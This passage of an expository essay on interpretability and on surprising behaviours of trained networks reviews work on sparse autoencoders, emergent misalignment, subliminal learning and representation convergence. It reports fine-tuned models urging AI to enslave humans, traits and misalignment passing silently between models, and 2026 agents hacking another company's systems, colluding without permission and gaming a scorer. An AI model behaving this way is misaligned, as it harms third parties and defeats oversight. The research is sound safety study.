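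Another failure, more worrying for safety, occurred when the team gave the model a request for malware in scrambled capital letters. The model refused, but nobody could trace why, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. People who want to misuse a model are likely to write odd prompts, and the method is weakest on those. So Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

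People also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought the feature for "6 plus 9" meant "the sum ends in 5". They noticed the mistake only because addition is simple enough to check a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. They can't check a feature labelled "harmful request" on every possible input.

### When simple probes did better

If dictionaries of features capture what a model represents, they should help with practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared linear probes with detectors built on sparse autoencoders. A linear probe, about the simplest kind of detector, learns weights from labelled examples, multiplies the activations by those weights, and compares the sum with a threshold.

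The test used new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, so a detector that had learned accidental patterns in its training examples would do badly. The sparse autoencoders did worse than the probes, which also took little compute. The test should have favoured the autoencoders, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns. Because of this result and parallel work, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

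Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using a range of datasets on which concepts are hard to detect. Autoencoders sometimes beat ordinary probes on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes brought no consistent improvement. The two results are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. The team adds in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness. If so, reducing Haiku's 21.7 per cent to 10 would not necessarily make the features more useful.

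These results count against sparse autoencoders as detectors more than as tools for discovery. To train a probe, someone has to know what to look for and collect labelled examples, and nobody had thought to label examples of "the sum is near 92". A probe also doesn't explain how a model recognises harmful intent. Still, one would expect a model that refuses harmful requests to represent harmful intent. If the features were a faithful list of the model's concepts, a detector built on them should at least have matched a probe.

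### Is complete reverse engineering still a sensible goal?

Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, used to hope that researchers would fully reverse-engineer language models, much as an engineer might recover a program's source code. He had given up that hope by July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that full understanding "hasn't really panned out" because models are too complex and messy. He sees no realistic way to understand them well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

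But he thinks that interpretability has already helped with safety and can help more if researchers accept that their understanding will stay incomplete. Wiblin, summarising the episode, suggests aiming to detect 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time, and using other techniques to fill the gaps. Taken literally, this would catch a given concept at a given moment 81 per cent of the time. That rate would help someone monitoring thousands of conversations for a common problem, but it is far too low to guarantee that a model will never do something.

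In December 2025, the team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now chooses problems that it thinks matter directly for making advanced AI go well, and measures progress by results on practical tasks that stand in for those problems. It called on other researchers to do the same.

Ameisen and colleagues had given reasons to keep improving the tools earlier that year. Their features became more accurate and easier to interpret as the dictionaries grew, and they could tell from the failures what to fix next, starting with attention. They hoped that better ways of decomposing a model would reveal new mechanisms, and that these would suggest still better decompositions. These reasons hold even if the work is never complete.

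A comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to choosing research by its foreseeable benefits, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. That is true, but the same argument would justify almost any research, including the many programmes that led nowhere. The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more precisely that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods that never look inside a model, the work that survives will be whatever scores best on the chosen measure, whether or not anyone understands the model better. For example, the study of addition would score nothing if the measure were how well a method detects harmful prompts.

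Researchers who want to understand models still need to test whether they do, or they will end up with plausible stories about features. The experiments on Dallas, rhymes and spiders are such tests, because in each one researchers used an account of the mechanism to predict what an intervention would do. The Jacobian lens also suggests that the two camps disagree less than their slogans imply. Gurnee and colleagues did not try to reconstruct a whole model, but they found steps in its reasoning that did not appear in its output and used them to audit its behaviour.

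Even if every graph were readable, a collection of graphs for single prompts would not explain a model. That would require knowing how its features interact on all prompts, which superposition also makes difficult. In the toy layer, "French" and "food" have a dot product of −1/2, although they are unrelated. Among millions of features, Ameisen and colleagues find strong connections between some that are never active together, so these connections never affect the output. They can filter out many of them by checking which features occur together in real text, but this risks discarding real connections through which one feature keeps another inactive.

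The premise that people understand trained networks poorly can no longer fairly be stated as "nobody knows how these models do anything." Researchers know a good deal about how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, and they can change its answers in ways that mostly make sense. But nobody has explained a whole language model. In the small 18-layer model, two-digit addition alone involved 2,931 prominent features, and the dictionary had 10 million.

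## Which behaviours of language models did researchers fail to predict?

If researchers can explain only small parts of a language model, they should sometimes be wrong about what it will do. They have been wrong several times in recent years, and learned from it. Few people guessed in the mid-2010s that a system that predicts the next token would write original verse or summarise long documents. Rothschild compares AI development to a very expensive scientific experiment. In principle, anyone could calculate how a network will behave after training, since the calculation is only arithmetic. But it is as much work as the training itself, so in practice people find out by building the network.

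A surprise shows that somebody's expectations were wrong, but how much it proves depends on whether they had stated those expectations beforehand, how confident they were, and how many of their other predictions came true. Most surprises in machine learning have no such record. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* describes how two OpenAI researchers discovered that a small model can suddenly learn addition long after it seems to have failed. They had accidentally left the experiment running for days, and nobody had written down a forecast.

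### Insecure code and bad advice

One surprise from 2025 is at least partly documented. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, wanted to know whether language models can describe habits they picked up in fine-tuning. They paired each of 6,000 requests for computer code with an answer that contained a security hole, without mentioning the holes anywhere, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on these pairs.

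*The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reports that the team then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o to rate the security of its own code, and it answered 15 out of 100. It rated its own alignment at 40, which led the team to investigate further. The model refused to give them a recipe for napalm, but when they asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored, it sometimes recommended taking expired medication or said that AI should enslave humans.

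The team named this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 per cent on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, also fine-tuned, gave such answers less often than the fine-tuned GPT-4o, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini gave none unless the question asked for code.

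The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports several variations that helped to narrow down the cause:

| What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Secure code in answer to the same requests | No misalignment |
| Users ask for insecure code, for educational purposes | No misalignment |
| 500 different examples instead of 6,000 | Little misalignment |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the request | Misalignment only when the trigger appears |

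The educational version is the most informative because only the requests in the training data changed, while the model's answers stayed the same. Training on insecure code is therefore not enough to produce the effect. It seems to matter whether it would be bad to give that user such code.

Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results "highly surprising". These ratings are better evidence than the team's own memory of being surprised, since people who know a result tend to think they expected it. But the ratings aren't probabilities, and we can't tell from them what the researchers would have predicted if someone had shown them the training data.

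### The toxic persona

OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect within months, using incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects as well as code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, then looked for its cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and proceeded roughly like this:

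1. Run GPT-4o on the same questions before and after fine-tuning, and rank the features by how much more active they have become.
2. Take 1,000 features from near the top of the ranking. For each one, add a multiple of its direction to the original model's activations and see whether the answers become misaligned.
3. Keep the ten features with the strongest effect, and check that subtracting them from the fine-tuned models makes their answers better.
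4. Read the texts on which these ten are most active.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were related to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes a malicious character more active, because a more active malicious character makes those answers more likely. The model then also shows the character's other habits.

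A simplified calculation shows how this might work. It treats the model as a mixture of two writers, with numbers chosen for illustration. A malicious writer has a share of 1 per cent and writes insecure code half the time, while a helpful writer has the other 99 per cent and writes insecure code 5 per cent of the time. After one insecure example, Bayes' rule raises the malicious writer's share to 0.005/(0.005 + 0.0495), or 9 per cent. After two examples, it is 50 per cent. But if a teacher asks for insecure code to show a class, both writers will provide it, so the shares don't change. This would explain the result of the educational version of the experiment. The calculation can't be right in detail, since GPT-4o gave mostly normal answers even after 6,000 examples.

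The feature also gave an early warning. When the team mixed correct and incorrect training examples, the feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were incorrect, while the model's score on the misalignment test stayed at zero until the proportion was higher. Wang and colleagues say the work made them more optimistic about sparse autoencoders, unlike the DeepMind team, whose autoencoders performed worse than simple probes. Wang's team also says this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew which misbehaviour to look for.

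Reversing the effect took little training. Misalignment fell to 0.1 per cent after about 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly quick recovery in another model they had trained on risky financial advice. But their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the quick recovery largely disappeared when they controlled for length. So at least some of these quick recoveries may depend on superficial properties of the data.

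### Was it predictable after all?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation. Before fine-tuning a model, they averaged its activations on the questions in the fine-tuning data. They then measured how far its activations on 822 other questions lay from this average. The closer a question was to the average, the more malicious the model's answers to it tended to be after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

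This is a real prediction from the model's internals, though the main reported correlation comes from the layer where it was highest. But it predicts where misalignment will appear, and researchers had not expected misalignment to appear at all. If someone replaced the bad medical advice in the training data with good advice, the questions would stay the same and so would every distance, so the distances alone could not show which dataset is dangerous.

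Li and colleagues also cast doubt on the idea of a single persona. When they rewrote bad advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average. In one model, the direction associated with misalignment after training on medical advice had almost nothing in common with the one after training on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its answers worse. Wang and colleagues had also found that their code model misbehaved differently from the others.

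Part of the disagreement is about measurement. *Position* (2026), a critique of this kind of research, reports fine-tuning models on harmless but unusual preferences, such as odd tastes in art. In two experiments, 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of the coherent answers counted as misaligned, about the same rate as other researchers had found after training on malicious code. A rate of 5 per cent is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned malice from its data. But other experiments have found far higher rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 26.8 to 34.5 per cent for three models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and sport. Two models with similar overall rates can still misbehave in quite different ways, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

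### A trait passed on through numbers

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger result, which they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the "teacher", that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the "student", on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

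Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After fine-tuning on 10,000 lists from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in up to 50.4 per cent of answers when every prompt began with Qwen's default instructions, and in up to 97.9 per cent when the instructions called the model ChatGPT instead. The same procedure had no effect with dolphins.

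*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that small changes to the training data, such as paraphrasing or shuffling the numbers within the answers, destroy the effect. The student also has to start from the same weights as the teacher. If the numbers contained a code for "wolf", much as 666 is associated with the devil, other models could read it too, so the lists must carry something that only works in a near-identical network.

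Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the starting weights matter. It has nothing to do with language:

1. Teacher and student start with the same weights. The teacher takes one small training step towards a trait. Write d for the resulting change in its weights.
2. Choose any inputs, related to the trait or not. Let J be the table of slopes that shows how the outputs on these inputs change when each weight goes up a little. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about J·d.
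3. Train the student to reduce this difference. For the squared error, one step of gradient descent changes its weights in the direction Jᵀ·J·d, where Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped.
4. Take the dot product of the student's change and the teacher's change. Apart from the step size, it is |J·d|², the square of a length, so it can't be negative.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves at least partly in the same direction unless that change had no effect on the outputs for these inputs. Since the teacher's step improved its score on the trait, the student's step also improves the student's score, or at least does not worsen it, as long as both steps are small.

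This can happen in a network with only two weights, a and b. Suppose both start at zero, the "number" output is a + b, and the "wolf" output is a. Training the teacher to favour wolves raises a to 0.2, which also raises its number output to 0.2. The student is trained only to match that number. Both of its weights affect the number output equally, so gradient descent raises each to 0.1. Its wolf output is now 0.1, half the teacher's, although no training example mentioned wolves. A student with different starting weights might have different slopes, so that its wolf output is −a. Matching the same number would then lower that output to −0.1.

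### The same effect in a digit classifier

If the theorem applies to neural networks in general, the effect should also occur in networks that process no language. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeats an experiment that Cloud and colleagues devised to test this. The network classifies images of handwritten digits and has two hidden layers of 256 units each. It has one output for each digit and three extra outputs that have no assigned meaning.

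The teacher has ten outputs for digits and three extra outputs, and it learns to classify digits using only the ten. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did, but trains only on images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's three extra outputs. Kitkana and Arora ran this 100 times with different random seeds, and the students classified real digits correctly 55 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

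This works because all 13 outputs depend on the same hidden layers. The teacher's training changed those layers, which also changed the meaningless outputs. By learning to match those outputs, the student reproduced some of the changes in its own hidden layers, where its ten digit outputs could use them. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives this in detail and explains why more of the ability carries over when there are more extra outputs, and why noise works better than real images.

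The theorem covers only a single small step, while training takes many. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), it does not guarantee that later steps still go in the right direction once the teacher has moved far from the starting weights. Kitkana and Arora therefore checked at each step whether the student's update also improved its digit classification. It did so at 78 per cent of steps, but only slightly. On average, the update that would match the extra outputs and the one that would improve classification were at an angle of 89.6 degrees, where 90 would mean they were unrelated.

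To test whether such a weak tendency could be the cause, researchers removed it by subtracting the part of any update that would have helped with digits. The students still learned to match the extra outputs just as well, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent.

It is less clear whether the theorem explains the large effects in language models. Fine-tuning often uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the prompt. When the team trained the wolf student with Qwen's default instructions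 but tested it without any, the rate fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports no effect in three open models when all the weights were trainable. It also reports none with plain gradient descent, although the students fitted the numbers about as well as those that did pick up the trait. These results are consistent with the theorem, which covers plain gradient descent on all the weights. The theorem guarantees only that the student will not move the wrong way, and the movement may be too small to notice. Something else must make the movement large in language models. Cloud and colleagues got the effect reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not say how its fine-tuning service works.

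Even so, this is the clearest case so far of a discovery about language models that also applies to neural networks in general. Researchers could have found the effect without a language model, since the proof needs only decades-old calculus and the digit classifier trains in minutes. But they looked for it only after getting an odd result about animals from language models.

Developers often train a student model on a teacher model's output. If the two share their starting weights, checking that output for harmful content may not be enough, since Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can still pass from teacher to student.

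### Do abilities appear suddenly?

An older dispute concerns what happens when developers train larger models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models, and asked whether even larger models would have more of them.

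In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness was often a product of how researchers kept score. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Success on the ten-token answer |
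|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

The left column rises in equal steps. The right column barely changes at first, but when the left column rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the model goes from failing nine times in ten to succeeding more often than not. A researcher who plotted only the right column would have seen an ability appear suddenly, but could have predicted it by also plotting the left column, extending that line, and calculating the right column from it.

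Some sudden jumps in ability disappear when researchers use continuous measures. Others remain, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate. For example, models of the same size that start from different random weights can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. The average score at each size may rise gradually as models get larger, even if no single model has partly acquired the ability.

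*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a counterexample to Schaeffer's claim: a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Changing the measure can't remove that threshold, but anyone who knows the task and the number of layers can predict which side of it a model will fall on. An ability can therefore appear suddenly and still be predictable, and one that improves gradually can go unpredicted if nobody thought to measure the quantity that was improving.

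Researchers had a similar argument about double descent, a finding from 2018. As some models grow, their error on new data falls, rises and falls again, although according to classical statistics it should keep rising once a model is too complex for its data. Alicia Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that this pattern is an illusion, because the number of weights is a poor measure of complexity, and that the classical theory fits when a better measure is used. In both disputes, at least part of the surprise came from which quantities researchers chose to plot.

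Misalignment is harder to settle in this way because, as Rao and colleagues point out, it has no smooth, well-calibrated measure. In their tests, another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100, and reasonably coherent answers counted as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. A sudden rise in the misalignment rate could mean that many answers slipped from 35 to 25.

### Agents outside their authorised scope

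In the experiments so far, researchers set up conditions to produce or measure an effect. In 2026, developers reported unplanned misbehaviour by agents. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their computer security skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research and published a report in August. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately but communicated without permission, and agents spent days working together to make the test's scorer accept cheating.

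The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions similar reports from Anthropic and dozens of further incidents that METR had documented across all the major AI companies. METR had already concluded in its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, or to seem to. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

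Such incidents are good evidence that developers can't yet reliably predict or control what their agents do, since no company wants its agents to break into another company. They are weaker evidence of what caused the behaviour. METR wants companies to investigate what "motives" lay behind the worst incidents and how training produced them. Such investigations are needed because the explanation isn't obvious even with full records of what the agents did.

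### How much a surprise proves

In one respect the agents did what people had expected. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, listed reward hacking as one of five practical safety problems. A system hacks its reward if it finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, for example by trying to fool a scorer. The paper came out before transformers existed, and its argument didn't depend on knowing what happens inside a network. If training rewards a score, it will favour whatever raises the score, including cheating.

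People can foresee a type of failure from the way developers train a system, but in 2016 they could not say which systems would cheat, how often, or how far they would go. Nobody seems to have made a comparable general forecast of emergent misalignment, and the survey suggests that even specialists found the result odd.

Surprises also get more attention than successful predictions. Suppose researchers correctly predict the results of 980 out of 1,000 fine-tuning experiments. The 20 failures may well produce the 20 best-known papers, and someone who read only those papers would conclude that researchers can't predict how fine-tuning will turn out. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes be surprised, because events given a 5 per cent chance should happen about 5 per cent of the time. To judge how well researchers predict results, we need to know what share of all their predictions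 fail, including predictions about experiments in which nothing strange happened.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, set up a test of this kind. They fine-tuned 17 language models on 32 datasets and checked each resulting model for 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery. This gave them more than 5,000 questions of the form "Will training this model on these data make it noticeably more deceptive?" In the final test, the answer was yes for about 22 per cent of the questions.

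The researchers then asked leading language models to predict the answers from a sample of the training data. They scored each forecaster by the chance that it would give a higher probability of yes to a randomly chosen question whose answer was yes than to one whose answer was no. Random guessing scores 0.5. The language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models predicting the effect of training on themselves did worse than guessing.

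Chen and colleagues built a forecaster for the task, and it scored 0.80 on stronger models and on datasets that they had kept out of its training. Its probabilities had an average squared error of 0.134. Always predicting 22 per cent, the share of answers that were yes, would give an error of 0.17, so the improvement is real but modest. All the forecasters were AI systems, so the test doesn't show how well human experts would do. The misbehaviour consisted of choosing bad answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match what a model does in conversation.

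Nearly all of the forecaster's skill comes from one step, in which a language model reads the training data and rates how broadly the data encourage bad behaviour. The method does not require looking at the target model's weights or activations. Researchers may therefore be able to predict some of what surprised them in 2025 before anyone can explain it, as they did with the loss of larger models.

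## Do findings about language models hold for other trained networks?

The specimen argument treats language models as examples of trained networks in general, so it works only if some findings about them also hold for other networks. At least one does, since subliminal learning also occurs in a digit classifier. Universality is the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar data learn similar features and circuits. Discussions of it often conflate three questions: whether two networks represent things similarly, whether they compute with similar circuits, and whether the same research methods work on both.

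The answers can differ even for tiny networks. Here are the hidden activations of the two exclusive-or networks, one of which counts its inputs while the other takes the difference between them:

| Input | Counting network | Difference network |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

The counting network has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and very different ones for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The difference network has the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and very different ones for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The two networks have different representations and circuits, so these findings about one don't hold for the other, but a researcher can learn something about either with the same method, holding a hidden unit at zero.

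### How to measure whether two networks agree

Comparing activations unit by unit doesn't work, because the seventh unit of one network has no particular connection with the seventh unit of another. Researchers instead compare which items are close together in each network:

1. Give both networks the same n items. If one network processes images and the other text, use photographs and their captions.
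2. For each item, find its k nearest neighbours in each network's activations.
3. Take the share of neighbours that both networks agree on, and average it over all items.

Suppose there are 11 animals and k is 3. The otter's nearest neighbours are the beaver, the seal and the mink in one network, and the beaver, the seal and the duck in the other. The networks agree on two out of three, so the otter scores 0.67. If the second network's neighbours were picked at random from the ten other animals, each of the first network's three would have a 3 in 10 chance of being among them. The chance level is 0.3, or k/(n − 1) for n animals. With 1,001 animals it would be 0.003, and a score of 0.67 would be much further above chance.

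Neighbour overlap ignores distances. For example, one network might place a cat, a dog, a lorry and a bus on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 7, and another might place them at 0, 1, 50 and 90. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for k = 1 is perfect. But the distance from lorry to bus is twice the distance from cat to dog in the first network and forty times in the second. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items and are sensitive to such differences.

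### The same network, trained again

The least demanding test of universality is to train the same network again from different random weights. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained this way. They correlated the activations of every pair of neurons across models over 100 million tokens, and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs. Removing these neurons makes the models' predictions significantly worse, according to *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025).

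The percentage could be low even if the models learned the same things. If features are directions, one network could store "French" in a single unit while another spreads it across many, so that no single unit in the second matches. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters store the same features in different directions. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations worse than guessing their average would. After the second model's activations were rotated, with a single rotation fitted on one batch, the autoencoder worked almost as well as on its own model. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so the two models' activations must have had nearly the same shape.

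The finding comes from a preprint by an independent researcher, and nobody knows yet whether it holds for models with billions of parameters. It also casts doubt on a common test for shared features, which checks whether two autoencoders' dictionaries contain similar directions. By that test, 98 per cent of the features matched between models, even though each model's autoencoder was useless on the other model.

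Dictionaries can also fail to match when they come from the same network. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes retraining sparse autoencoders with new random seeds. With 512 features, 91.8 per cent had a match in the retrained dictionary, but with 32,768 features only 54.5 per cent did. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that an average of 93.3 per cent matched for a dictionary of 15 features, while others had found about 30 per cent for large dictionaries. If two dictionaries for the same network share only half their features, a similar overlap between dictionaries for two networks is not evidence that the networks differ.

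For circuits, the best evidence concerns attention heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small architectures from scratch, most of them 50 times each. They matched each head with the head in the same layer of another copy that had the most similar attention pattern, measured by cosine similarity (1 means identical proportions). In a model with eight layers, the average best match was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper models had less stable middle layers, and in the later layers the unstable heads affected the output more than the stable ones.

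It is hard to say how bad 0.70 is without a chance level. For example, a head that spreads its attention equally over all tokens so far does something quite different from one that attends only to the current token, yet their cosine similarity is 0.78 on a prompt of three tokens and 0.30 on a prompt of 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls as prompts get longer, but part of that fall would occur even for unrelated heads. They also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble other heads in their own layer more than heads in the middle layers do, which makes a good match easier to find there.

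One study found that the running vector (the residual stream) varied much less between trained copies of a model than the attention heads did. So copies seem to be more alike in what they represent than in which heads compute it. A researcher who finds a circuit in one trained model should check for it in a second copy before attributing it to the architecture. Training choices matter too, since heads became considerably more stable across copies with an optimiser that keeps weights small.

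*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracks how small models trained from four random seeds develop during training. It describes an "astonishing degree of universality" in their large-scale structure, along with some unexplained differences.

### Other sizes and architectures

Language models of different sizes also represent data fairly similarly. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the 3-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, an open copy of Meta's LLaMA, with each other, and did the same for pairs of image networks. For these same-modality pairs, the neighbour overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 even when the search covered millions of items.

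They also tested six language models from different families on descriptions of photographs. Within a category, such as photographs of one dog breed, they ranked all pairs of descriptions by distance and correlated the rankings of different models. The correlations were very high, between 0.94 and 0.98. But different companies' models learn from much the same web pages, so we can infer little from this about how much the architecture contributes.

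State-space models are a better test because they work differently from transformers. Mamba, the best-known one, has no attention heads. It compresses the text so far into a fixed-size state, which it updates at every token. In 2024 Junxuan Wang and colleagues compared Mamba with a transformer and found that most features of one had a similar counterpart in the other. Both also had a circuit for continuing repeated text, which in transformers uses the heads that complete "Aunt Sally". One small difference was that Mamba wrote the information about each token into its state one position later. This is evidence about circuits as well as representations, though only about one fairly simple circuit.

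Diffusion language models are harder to compare with ordinary transformers. They fill in or revise many positions at once over several passes, so their attention heads can use later tokens as well as earlier ones. A head could do the same job as one in an ordinary transformer but have a different attention pattern, and Bali's measure would then give a low score.

### Images and text

Much of the early research on whether networks form similar representations compared only image networks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Language models let researchers ask whether networks also do so when they learn from different kinds of data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that they increasingly do, and hypothesize that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

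Their reasoning is that photographs and sentences are both traces of the same world. As a network has to do more tasks, fewer representations will serve for all of them, so capable networks should end up alike. They also worked out an idealised case in which the similarity between two things in a network is, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = ln [ P(a and b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

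If red and orange each occur in 10 per cent of scenes, they would occur together in 1 per cent by chance. If they actually occur together in 2 per cent, their PMI is ln 2, or 0.69. It makes no difference whether a network learns this from photographs or from descriptions that mention the colours.

The main new evidence came from comparing language models and image networks on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more often the captions it represented similarly belonged to images that an image network also represented similarly. Larger image networks also agreed more with language models.

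#### The choice of measure

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of image and language models and found that part of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. They identified two problems:

- Wider models have longer activation vectors. For measures such as CKA, longer vectors give higher scores even when two sets of activations are unrelated, unless there are many more items than dimensions.
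- Deeper models have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs of layers, and models with 24 and 80 layers have 1,920, so the best score is more likely to be high by luck.

To correct for this, they shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, then recalculate the best score. After many shuffles, they take the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed, call it τ, and convert the original score s into (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a τ of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.40 with a τ of 0.32. The converted scores are 0.125 and 0.118, so the large model's apparent advantage disappears.

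The correction changed the results a lot for some similarity measures and very little for others. The correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

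Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend. CKA's chance level varies between layers, and the best shuffled score tends to come from the layers where it is highest, which need not be the layers where the two models really agree. If that chance level grows quickly with model size, subtracting it can turn a rising trend into a falling one. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, whose raw scores grew faster than the chance level, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89.

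When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers and prepared the activations as Huh's team had, CKA kept its trend after correction in all four families they tested. They conclude that whether distances converge is still an open question. The evidence on both sides is thin. They had only three LLaMA-1 models, and three sizes fall in perfect order by chance one time in six. In another family, leaving out a step that clips extreme activations reversed the trend for both CKA and neighbour overlap. So even the neighbour-overlap result, which survived the correction by Gröger and colleagues, depends on how researchers prepare the data.

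*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates the question of which items are related from how far apart they are. One of its measures links all the items into a tree with the smallest possible total length and checks how many links two networks share. The overlap grows with model size, but Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the measure mostly repeats the local result rather than showing agreement about the overall structure.

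#### How detailed the agreement is

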